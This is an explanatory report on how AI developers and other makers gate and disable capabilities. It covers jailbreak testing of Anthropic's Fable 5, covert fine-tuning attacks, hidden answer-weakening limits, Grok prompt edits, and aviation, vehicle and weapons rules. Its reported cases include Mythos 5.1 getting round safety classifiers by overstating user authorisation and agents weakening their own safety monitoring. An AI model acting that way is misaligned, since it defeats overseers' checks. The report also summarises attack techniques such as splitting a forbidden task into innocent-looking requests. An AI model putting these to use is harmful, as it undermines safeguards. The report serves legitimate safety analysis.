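Anthropic's automated attacker could backtrack and split a task into smaller ones. It completed 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with the older Opus 4.7. This is the best evidence that the new safeguards made a difference, because Anthropic ran the same attacker against all three models. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

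The UK institute's result is the strongest evidence against the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete long attacks, but they were still modifying the technique when Anthropic released the model.

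The institute warned against reading these times as a measure of strength. It had little time, its results were interim, and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks for the first time, so the times can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger or weaker than other models the institute has tested.

Anthropic's goal was for its safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by leading experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. They lasted hours against single questions, but they held against complete long attacks, which are more dangerous, for as long as the institute had tested them.

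Anthropic hopes to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that investigators can look for attacks spread across many separate requests.

### The Amazon report and the June shutdown

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June, three days after the launch, placed both models under export controls.

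The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Location signals like those in Apple's region check would not reveal a person's citizenship.

Judging by the order, the government considered the bypass a national security risk too urgent to wait for Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic considered it minor. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety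 margin, and not to any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Anthropic's argument is persuasive about what the Amazon researchers obtained, since code that Haiku 4.5 can write gives an attacker nothing new. Its comparison is weaker evidence of what others might have obtained by developing the technique further. The UK testers had taken about two days to get from single answers to multi-step tasks. Anthropic also chose the models for the comparison and had a stake in the result, because it had a product to restore.

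Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, some government experts had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order suggests.

To fix the problem, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the technique from the report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

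On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

Hosting made both the shutdown and the repair possible, because Anthropic could change the gate for every user at once. But its customers lost a tool they had paid for, without warning and through no fault of their own.

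### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The underlying model was better at hacking than its predecessor and produced a working attack in 98.0% of the Firefox attempts, up from 88.4%. Anthropic therefore chose a wide safety margin again. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than the company's less capable Opus 5 did.

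Part of the improvement came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks searching finished programs without their source code, because attackers more often work that way. The safeguards also interfere less with repairing known flaws and responding to break-ins. Hugging Face's security team had needed that kind of help in July.

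Outside testers again found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that anyone could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask for 100 harmful pieces of information and 100 dual-use ones. It got two useful answers, both dual-use.

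Trajectory Labs found a weakness that better classifiers may not fix. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never disclosed the overall goal to Fable 5.1. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. No single request was clearly harmful, so to stop them a stricter classifier would have had to block ordinary programming help.

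Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but this is a prediction, not a test result. If the prediction is wrong, an attacker could use the strong model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and a weak, unguarded model for the rest.

The new model also relied more than Fable 5 did on protections outside the model itself. Without outer safeguards or standing instructions, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests on a range of subjects, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. With the instructions from Anthropic's consumer app, the figure was 99.53%. The graders were deliberately strict, and many of the failed responses discouraged the harmful act but gave too much practical detail.

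Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, again split into a guarded public version and a less restricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through the company's recently expanded verification programmes.

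### Who gets the less restricted version

Under vetted access, the maker opens the gate for selected people. Before June, about 200 organisations could use the earlier Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic had just announced 150 more. The company can also open one gate at a time. It planned to give selected biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its hacking safeguards still on.

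Anthropic also sells some of the hidden ability indirectly. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to search a business customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer gets this help from the stronger model but can't ask it for anything else.

OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work, and offered it to the most thoroughly vetted users. Unlike Anthropic, which loosens the safeguards around one set of weights, OpenAI put the looser behaviour into a separate set.

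Either scheme is only as reliable as its vetting. An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it today or why. A criminal could steal a password, or an approved employee could misuse the model. The company therefore still has to watch what vetted customers do. Anthropic's 30-day record lets it check Mythos 5 users as well as the public.

### Grok's image limits

A company that controls the servers can still restrict only some of the ways people reach a model, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, people on Musk's social network X were using Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed. On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later, X announced that it had stopped the account from editing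 photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

Journalists soon found that getting around the limits required no skill. The Guardian used a separate version of Grok, outside X, to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them undressing to bikinis, and could then post the results on X. The announced restriction covered Grok's account on X, but the same capability remained available in the separate version.

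Reuters ran a larger test for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to sexualise them, often saying that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but with so few requests, chance could explain the drop. Competing chatbots refused the same or similar requests.

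Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. The gate therefore worked where the public could most easily see the results, while the private chatbot stayed largely open. Nobody had to defeat a classifier or disguise a request, so the test reveals little about how well a determined company could block such images. But it shows that an announcement of new limits is poor evidence that they cover the whole product.

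### Fine-tuning through the provider

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy on them. The weights never leave the provider's servers, but the customer's examples still change them, which allows part of the attack that hosting was supposed to prevent. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

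Providers responded by screening customers' examples for harmful material. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got around this screening by training GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless but together taught it to read requests and write answers in a code. The trained model acted on 99% of harmful instructions in that code. Its answers got past filters that would have caught them in plain English, and it behaved normally in ordinary safety tests.

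A provider can guard against harmful fine-tuning by having a safe model write the first words of each answer, because an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2025) got around this defence by training models to refuse first and then help anyway. The attack succeeded on 57% of harmful requests with GPT-4o and 72% with Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 reward for reporting the weakness.

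*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning made hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The newer models in the study seemed more vulnerable than the older ones. All these models are now out of date, and the experiments don't show whether the same methods would work on the strongest models of late 2026.

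Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a provider can test a fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, run separate classifiers on every conversation and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Fine-tuning might still weaken a probe like Fable 5's, because each probe is trained on one model's internal activity and fine-tuning can change that activity. The provider would then have to recheck the probe on each customer's version, or keep its most dangerous models out of the fine-tuning service.

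## Who can change the setting, and would anyone outside know?

A provider that can withdraw a customer's model can also alter it without telling the customer. Makers of cars and drones have similar power over products they have already sold. In several recent cases, outsiders found a change or a hidden setting before the maker explained it.

### Tesla's hidden setting

In 2023 an outside researcher found a setting in Tesla's software that stopped Autopilot from reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researcher called it "Elon mode", according to CleanTechnica's *The Feds Want to Know More About Tesla Autopilot’s Elon Mode* (2023).

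NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was already investigating how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. In a letter of 26 July, NHTSA (2023) told Tesla it was concerned that the company had introduced the setting in customers' cars, and that publicity might lead more drivers to try to turn it on. An attached order gave Tesla until 25 August to answer ten requests under oath. NHTSA asked how many engineering cars and how many customers' cars had the setting, how many had it switched on, and how to switch it on and off. It also asked why Tesla had put it in customers' cars and whether any car had crashed while using it. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $26,315 a day.

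The regulator knew little when it issued the order, which referred only to information "suggesting that it may be possible" for owners to change the setting themselves. Tesla may have created the setting for an innocent reason, since test drivers might need to drive for long periods without interruptions. If Tesla sends the same software to everyone, a setting meant for engineers could end up in customers' cars too, but that would not explain why it worked there.

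NHTSA made the order public on 29 August by posting the letter on its website (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot*, 2023). Tesla apparently replied, but NHTSA treated the answers as confidential (IoT World Today, *Tesla Autopilot Safety Faces More Scrutiny*). Owners therefore could not learn from the reply whether Tesla had ever turned the setting on in their cars.

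### Boeing's missing warning

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A cockpit alert is meant to warn pilots when the sensors' readings disagree. Boeing had told airlines that the alert was standard. In 2017, within several months of the first deliveries, Boeing engineers found that the alert worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display of the angle, according to the company statement in ASDNews (2019). Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reports that only about one-fifth of buyers had the display.

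The alert was therefore a dormant capability on most of the aircraft, because the software mistakenly checked for a paid option before running a function that should have run on every plane.

Boeing's engineers reviewed the problem and decided that "the existing functionality was acceptable" until a planned software update, according to CBS News. Boeing did not tell airlines or the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a false reading from one sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. Boeing informed the FAA in November 2018, 13 months after finding the fault, an FAA official told Reuters (Insurance Journal, 2019).

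The wider public learned the details in spring 2019. The trade publication AIN described the fault six days before Boeing issued its statement (AIN, *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert*, 2019). By then a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, had crashed, and like the first, it had no working alert.

Boeing said the alert was not necessary for safe flight. The alert might not have saved either plane, because it only reports that the sensors disagree and does not stop the software from pushing the nose down. But that is a poor reason for not disclosing the fault. An undisclosed fault can be worse than having no alert, because a crew that believes the alert works may take its absence as a sign that the sensors agree.

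### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese drone maker, announced its change publicly. Its drones had checked their satellite position against a map of restricted areas and, by default, would not enter or take off from them (Fortune, 2015). Users with verified accounts could unlock some areas. From 13 January 2025, DJI's American apps only warned pilots about most of these places. DJI renamed the restricted zones "Enhanced Warning Zones" and replaced its own map with the FAA's (DJI, 2025). It had started making similar changes in Europe a year earlier.

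In a reply to critics later that week, DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not required manufacturers to block flights in restricted areas. They had instead required drones to broadcast an identity, like a licence plate. DJI's block also delayed legitimate flights, because a pilot who got instant official approval still had to wait for DJI staff to review a separate request, which could hold up emergency services. Finally, DJI's map did not always match the FAA's.

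The delays and the poor map were real problems, but DJI could presumably have fixed both without removing the block, by adopting the FAA's map and automatically unlocking an area for any pilot with official approval. DJI also claimed that the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from taking off. DJI said the European change had produced no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures.

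Some critics suspected a political motive, since the US government had restricted DJI's products. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, it was unclear whether this had played a part. DJI denied it, and the earlier European change supports the denial. Because DJI had announced the change, people could debate the company's reasons within days, but they could not make it restore the block.

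### Edits to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's provider usually places a **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. Editing a few lines of it can change the answers every user gets, without retraining. xAI had three public failures with Grok's instructions in 2025.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to inspection, to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt let users find the change, but xAI's internal controls had failed to stop one employee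 from changing the product for everyone.

On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a picture of a dog. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised tighter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

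An employee who makes such an edit without permission bypasses the gate from inside the company. With a manager's approval, the same edit would be an authorised change. Users see the same result either way, and outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody in charge approved these edits.

The third failure came from an ordinary software update on the night of 7 July, after which Grok posted antisemitic material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update mistakenly restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause by removing different instructions and testing the effect, according to its explanation as quoted by Willison (2025). The company identified three lines, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".

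Willison, quoted by Gruber (2025), pointed out that this line was missing from the prompt history that xAI had promised to publish. The omission may have been accidental. If staff copied new prompts to the public page by hand, they could easily have missed instructions that an update had revived from old code. Willison recommended that the page update automatically whenever xAI starts using new instructions.

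Even a complete prompt history might not explain a change in Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as fine-tuning, but a routine model update could also have caused the change.

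### Fable 5's invisible limits

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately hid one of the model's gates from users. The gate covered help with building the most advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or training systems. Users saw a notice when Fable's other new safeguards blocked a request, but this one made Fable give a weaker answer without any notice.

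Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the system card's original description. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity while it answered, or fine-tune a small number of its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards. It later explained why it had hidden the gate, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with fewer false alarms, and release the model sooner.

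Anthropic had disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and readers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling the loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. It kept the limits but made them as visible as Fable's other safeguards.

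*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse this help, whether for safety or competition, but was wrong to hide the refusal. This seems right. Hiding a gate does make it harder to get past, because attackers cannot learn from a block they never see. But it also harms researchers whom the gate stops by mistake, because they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer when an open refusal would have let them switch to another model.

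The episode also shows a weakness in company records. On 11 June Anthropic replaced the system card's description of the hidden limits. A changelog at the front records the replacement, but the original wording and the 0.03% estimate now exist only in copies other people made.

AI agents, as well as people, can alter safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission.

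### Rules on military use

A company can change a rule of use by editing a web page. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, though it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. The Intercept, a news site, drew attention to the deletion. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

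Anyone with a saved copy of the old page can detect this kind of change. A company's agreements with particular customers are much harder to find out about, because a contract can contain exceptions that aren't in the public policy.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms of this kind. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

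In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over companies it considers essential to national security, or to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk on 3 March, and that three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's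 products within 180 days.

The Pentagon wanted the law, not a supplier, to limit what it could do with Claude. It also worried about Anthropic's control of the model. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument, writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised work.

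Anthropic was concerned that the government could use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. A promise to use it only lawfully might not prevent either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets limits, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Putting the limits in a contract gives the supplier a say in whether they change.

Each side therefore feared a change to a gate that the other controlled. The Pentagon's fear is technically plausible, since Fable 5's hidden limits showed in June that Anthropic could weaken answers on a chosen subject without telling the user. That is a reason to control how suppliers update military software, but not necessarily to remove restrictions on its use. The Pentagon could ask for a fixed version of the model, test each update before accepting it, and still agree to the two exceptions.

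Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI use. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on the other power, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, by two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

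### How an outsider could detect a change

Outsiders have four main ways to find out that somebody has changed a gate.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published change log | The date and exact wording of a change | Anything the maker leaves out |
| Version hash | Any alteration to a file the outsider can read | What the alteration does, and settings stored elsewhere |
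| Repeated testing | A change in behaviour, whatever its cause | Rare triggers and changes aimed at particular users |
| Whistleblower | A hidden change and the reason for it | Changes that staff do not notice or are afraid to report |

Change logs are easy to keep and read, but they show only what the maker includes. xAI's log could show that somebody had edited the main prompt, but it did not include the old instructions behind the July failure. Automatic publication would fix that omission, but it would not help if the maker used a method the log does not cover, such as fine-tuning.

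A **version hash** is a digital fingerprint of a file, like the one an inspector could take of a weapon's program. Some vehicle rules already require carmakers to record software versions, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its hash. But this method would have missed several of the changes described here. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a hash of the weights cannot show which safeguards surround them. Two Teslas could also run the same software with the hidden setting on in only one of them. A useful hash would also have to cover the settings, prompts and classifiers.

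If the model is hosted, an outsider also has to trust the hash that the provider reports, because they cannot read the files on the provider's servers. An auditor with access to those servers could compare the reported hash with what is running.

Outsiders can test a model repeatedly without its maker's cooperation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates and found that the answers had changed. Changing only the prompt helped to isolate its effect. But the newspaper could do this only because xAI had published its old prompts, so testing and change logs work best together.

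Small changes are hard to detect because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of coding tasks, and a hidden change lowers this to 70%. A tester would need about 300 attempts before the change and 300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test.

Rarely triggered gates are even harder for outsiders to detect. If a gate affects 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden limits, a tester sending random requests would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Even then, the tester might mistake the weakened answer for an ordinary error. Someone who already suspected a limit on AI development could find it much faster by asking about that subject.

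If a provider changes the answers only for people unlike an outside tester, the tester will keep getting normal answers and miss the change. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could apply a hidden change to one demographic group, political party or individual, and that governments might press companies to do so.

In that case, the best evidence may come from an employee. Forethought recommends that AI companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under particular conditions. Staff who discovered one could then report it as a broken promise. Forethought also wants companies to publish standards for the whole system, including any software around the model, because the hidden limits on Fable contradicted Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which tells Claude to be open about any failure to help.

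Forethought considers such promises weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually. A promise gives no protection if the few people who know about a change all support it. Boeing's engineers knew about the faulty alert for more than a year before the company told the FAA, and by then a plane had crashed.

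## What must makers of aircraft, cars and weapons prove about a disabled function?

Regulators and armies require makers of aircraft, cars and weapons to produce evidence about a product before anyone uses it. Only the aviation standard requires direct proof that a disabled function will stay off. The car rules require makers to defend against tampering and control their own updates. Weapons reviews mostly examine whether an autonomous mode would be acceptable if somebody used it.

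### Deactivated code in aircraft

Most makers of aircraft software follow the standard DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts other ways of showing that software is safe, but a maker that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software's level. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

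**Deactivated code** is code that designers included on purpose but do not want to run, either on any aircraft or in some configurations. In 2010 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, an international committee on programming languages, gave the example of code that a hardware pin or software option switches on. **Dead code** cannot run in any operational configuration and corresponds to no requirement. It may be left over from an approach a programmer abandoned, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. Makers must remove dead code, but they can keep deactivated code if they show that it will not run by accident.

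Other industries classify unused code differently. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* groups functions that nobody uses with branches that the current configuration makes unreachable.

According to Johnson, in *Software Development*, the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, already required makers to describe how they would prevent deactivated code from being switched on. But it gave no guidance on designing that protection. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that the new version made deactivated code a concern from the start of a project. A maker now has to do the following.

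1. Identify the code in the plan it gives the regulator, and explain what will stop the code from running by accident.
2. Trace the code to a requirement, so that a reviewer can see why it is there.
3. Design and build a protection mechanism.
4. Develop the deactivated code in the same way as the rest of the program.
5. Account for the code when tests show that it did not run.

If no configuration uses a piece of code, the standard allows the maker to develop it to a lower level or test it less, because the maker mainly has to show that nothing can start it. Code that runs on some aircraft needs full testing in the configuration that uses it.

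A good safety record doesn't replace this evidence. A maker that cites years of safe flying to support its software has to consider whether part of the code was switched off during those years.

### One brake computer in two aircraft

Suppose a supplier sells the same brake computer for two aircraft, a large jet and a small one. Its program brakes the large jet automatically after landing, but automatic braking could burst the small jet's tyres, so it has to stay off there. The supplier wires three pins differently on each aircraft, and the program reads them when it starts. The pattern 110 means the large jet and 001 means the small one. If the program reads any other pattern, it leaves automatic braking off and reports a fault.

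The program would have to misread all three pins to mistake the small jet for the large one. If it misreads each pin on one flight in 100,000, and the errors are independent, it would make this mistake on one flight in 10¹⁵. With only one pin, it would make the mistake about ten times a year in a fleet that makes a million flights annually.

The errors might not be independent, though, because a mechanic who fits a cable made for the large jet gets all three pins wrong at once. The supplier could guard against this with a second check, such as comparing the pins with the aircraft type stored in another computer.

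The supplier also has to account for all the code. Say the program has 10,000 instructions, and tests of the small jet's requirements run 9,400 of them. The other 600 should all belong to automatic braking. Tests for the large jet run 590 of these, leaving ten that neither set of tests has run. The supplier may have forgotten a test or failed to write down a requirement. If neither explains the ten instructions, they are dead code and must be removed.

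Running the 590 instructions on the large jet shows that automatic braking works, but not that it stays off on the small jet. To test whether it stays off, the supplier might feed the computer wrong pin patterns, change a pin after the program has started, and interrupt the power during a landing.

The supplier has to revisit this evidence whenever it changes the program. Under the FAA's guidance, the supplier analyses what the change affects and repeats the tests that the analysis calls for. If mechanics load new software on the aircraft, they should be able to verify its part number, and a safeguard should prevent anyone from accidentally starting a load in flight.

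Airlines can change some software without asking the regulator each time, but only within limits the maker agreed with the regulator before the first certification. Software that enforces those limits must meet the same assurance level as the parts the airline can't change.

DO-178C addresses accidents, so it does not require the supplier to stop someone from deliberately rewiring the pins to turn on automatic braking in the small jet. A separate aviation standard, DO-326A, covers deliberate electronic interference.

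The process can also miss a function that fails to run when it should, such as Boeing's faulty 737 MAX alert. The argument for why following DO-178C should make software safe is largely implicit in the standard, but a report published through the FAA reconstructs it.

### What the UN rules require of carmakers

UN Regulations 155 and 156, adopted in 2020, cover cybersecurity and software updates in new cars. The European Union has applied both to all new cars since July 2024. The United States has not adopted them. It lets makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates problems afterwards.

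Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find, assess and respond to threats. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each type of car, the maker must also assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. After sale, it must keep watching for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

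An annex to the regulation lists threats that the maker has to consider, including false messages on the car's internal network, devices plugged into the diagnostic port, and unauthorised hardware added to the car. It also lists falsified mileage, which is often done by an owner or dealer, so the regulation covers attacks by people with legitimate access to the car.

Under Regulation 156, the maker can identify the approved software in each regulated system with an **RXSWIN**, a software identification number in which X stands for the UN regulation that governs the system. Steering software, for example, has an R79SWIN because Regulation 79 governs steering. For each number, the maker records the approved software versions and data for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can read the number through the diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. If the car doesn't store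 these numbers, the maker has to tell the authority which software versions belong to which approval.

The maker has to change the number only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. After a minor repair, the car keeps the same number, and the maker adds the new software version to its records.

Regulation 156 also requires the maker to determine and record beforehand whether a software update will enable a function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the car. The maker then has to consider whether the original test results still apply. Switching on a function remotely can therefore require a new approval even if all the code was already in the car. However, neither regulation contains a general duty to list every disabled function, whereas the plan under DO-178C lists deactivated code.

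### Would these rules stop an unlocking device?

Regulation 155 covers threats like the plug-in devices that open Tesla's region lock, because they are unauthorised hardware that sends false messages. But it doesn't require carmakers to make such devices impossible. For malicious messages on a car's internal network, its annex recommends only that carmakers consider ways to detect them. A carmaker could therefore meet the regulation and still sell a car that a €500 device can unlock.

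Tesla's remote shutdowns in April 2026 are the kind of reaction that Regulation 155 requires. But an authority could still question whether the original protection was adequate, because false network messages were on the UN list years before these devices went on sale.

Regulation 156 helps less against these devices. A device that sends false messages may leave the car's software unchanged, so an inspector who checked an unlocked Tesla's software number would probably see the approved one.

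Both regulations place duties on makers. They leave it to national law to decide whether it is an offence for an owner to install a device or for a shop to sell one. In South Korea, the police and prosecutors had to deal with the owners. The regulations also do little about older cars, because makers do not have to upgrade cars already on the road to the new standard.

### The legal review of new weapons

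Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, lawyers might ask whether a turret's automatic mode can distinguish a soldier from a civilian where the army plans to use it.

Each state reviews its own weapons. The treaty does not prescribe a method, require the state to publish the result or give an outside body the power to check it. A buyer has to make its own decision even if the seller's government has already reviewed the weapon, because the buyer may use it differently.

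Article 36 mentions only "new" weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in a 2006 guide that states also review existing weapons after a modification that changes how they work. On that reading, an army that bought a turret for use only with human approval should review it again before enabling automatic fire. According to the treaty's official commentary, a state need not foresee every possible misuse. It can therefore approve a supervised weapon without proving that the crew could never switch off the supervision.

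The United States has not joined the protocol, but the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a similar legal review before the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

### Testing and senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive permits autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot, because deciding where, when and how to use the weapon can be enough.

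All the weapons the directive covers have to pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests should provide enough confidence that failures will be rare and their consequences limited. The directive adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". The supplier in the brake example can leave automatic braking off whenever it is in doubt, but an army also counts it as a problem when a weapon fails to fire.

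Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the armed forces use them. The officials check the human controls, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the protection against tampering. Before use, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This makes sense for safety, but it may also let engineers change the weapon's gates quickly.

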